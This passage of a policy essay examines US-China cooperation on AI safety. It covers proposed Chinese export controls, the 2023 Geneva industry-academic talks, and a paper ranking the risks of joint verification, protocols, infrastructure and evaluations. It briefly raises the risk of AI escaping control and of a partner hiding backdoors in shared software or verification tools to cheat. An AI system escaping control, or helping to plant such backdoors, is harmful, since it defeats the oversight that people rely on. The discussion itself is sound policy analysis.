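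Two Chinese ministries have also proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say the change would address the risk that AI technology escapes control or spreads improperly, while still allowing normal international exchanges. If Beijing adopts the proposal, a joint study might need permission from both governments before a Chinese developer could share a controlled method. Like the American order on Fable 5, such a rule could block sharing but not require it.

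### The Geneva talks of 2023

Companies and scientists from the two countries had already tried talking without their governments in the lead. The Financial Times revealed in 2024 that representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private organisation that mediates conflicts, particularly in the Middle East, convened the meetings. One negotiator said that officials in the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about them.

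Several major AI companies were absent from this Track II dialogue. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, three of China's largest technology companies, did not take part. They may have declined, or the organisers may not have invited them. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend.

The participants discussed technical cooperation and ways to encourage investment in safety research. They also worked on policy proposals that fed into discussions around the UN Security Council's meeting on AI that July and Britain's AI summit in November. One participant told the newspaper that nobody could set international standards for AI safety "without agreement between this set of actors". That seems right about the American developers in the room, but the group did not include the Chinese companies that would have to follow the standards.

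The American developers in Geneva could speak for their own laboratories but had no authority from the US government. The Chinese institutions had ties to the state but did not run the country's largest AI companies, so Tsinghua, for example, could not have promised the Americans a test of a ByteDance model. In 1986, by contrast, the Soviet Academy of Sciences could promise American seismologists a site in Kazakhstan because the Soviet state controlled the land and eventually backed the project.

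Informal talks can still prepare for official ones, since participants learn which ideas the other side finds unacceptable before any government has to defend them. In the same year, Chinese AI scientists including Andrew Yao joined Western academics in calling for compulsory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and for developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. The statement did not bind any company, but scientists from both countries had agreed on specific demands that a government could turn into law.

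### What rivals could study together

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research two rivals could share with the least danger. They consider four risks. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the weaker side catch up, or reveal secrets about other sensitive technology. It might also let a dishonest partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

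They then consider these risks in four areas of work, and judge verification and common protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking an existing claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verification method would confirm or refute this, whereas an evaluator trying to discover what data the developer used would learn much more. Similarly, a method for measuring how much computing power a training run used need not help anyone train a better model. The paper compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. It also cites the Joint Verification Experiment as a Cold War precedent.

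Inspectors in a data centre might still notice its security systems while counting its chips, and a partner who helped design the method could build in a secret way to cheat. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. Joint design also has an advantage over separate work, because each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped to build.

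Protocols are written procedures and standards. Rivals can agree on them with little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. One of the paper's examples is a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on which details to report and to whom. The September channel lacks such a definition and rules, so writing them would be an obvious first task for the dialogue. Governments and companies may still try to write standards that favour their own products, as they have in other industries.

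Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can be riskier still when they test whether a model could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, since a good test may draw on secret knowledge of those weapons. Bessent's plan to exchange practices for testing models could therefore be fairly safe or quite dangerous, depending on what the two sides share. They could compare how long they test a model and who reviews the results without showing each other the test questions.

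The paper ranks areas of cooperation by risk and leaves their benefits for later work. This omission matters most for protocols, which are safe partly because participants learn little new from them. Verification may be more valuable, but its methods are immature. Bucknall and colleagues say that existing techniques for proving mathematically that software behaves as intended are inadequate for language models, and that secure ways of measuring computing use are only beginning to appear. This immaturity is also a reason for rivals to start with verification, because neither would be giving away much of a lead.

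Governments could begin work in both areas without asking much of companies. Officials and academics can draft an incident standard themselves. American and Chinese researchers already work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author. Researchers could try early verification methods on government and university computers.

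They would eventually have to test a method on a frontier training run, to see whether it worked at that scale and whether a determined developer could fool it. A company would have to let them into its data centre, and a rival government would want its own experts among the visitors.
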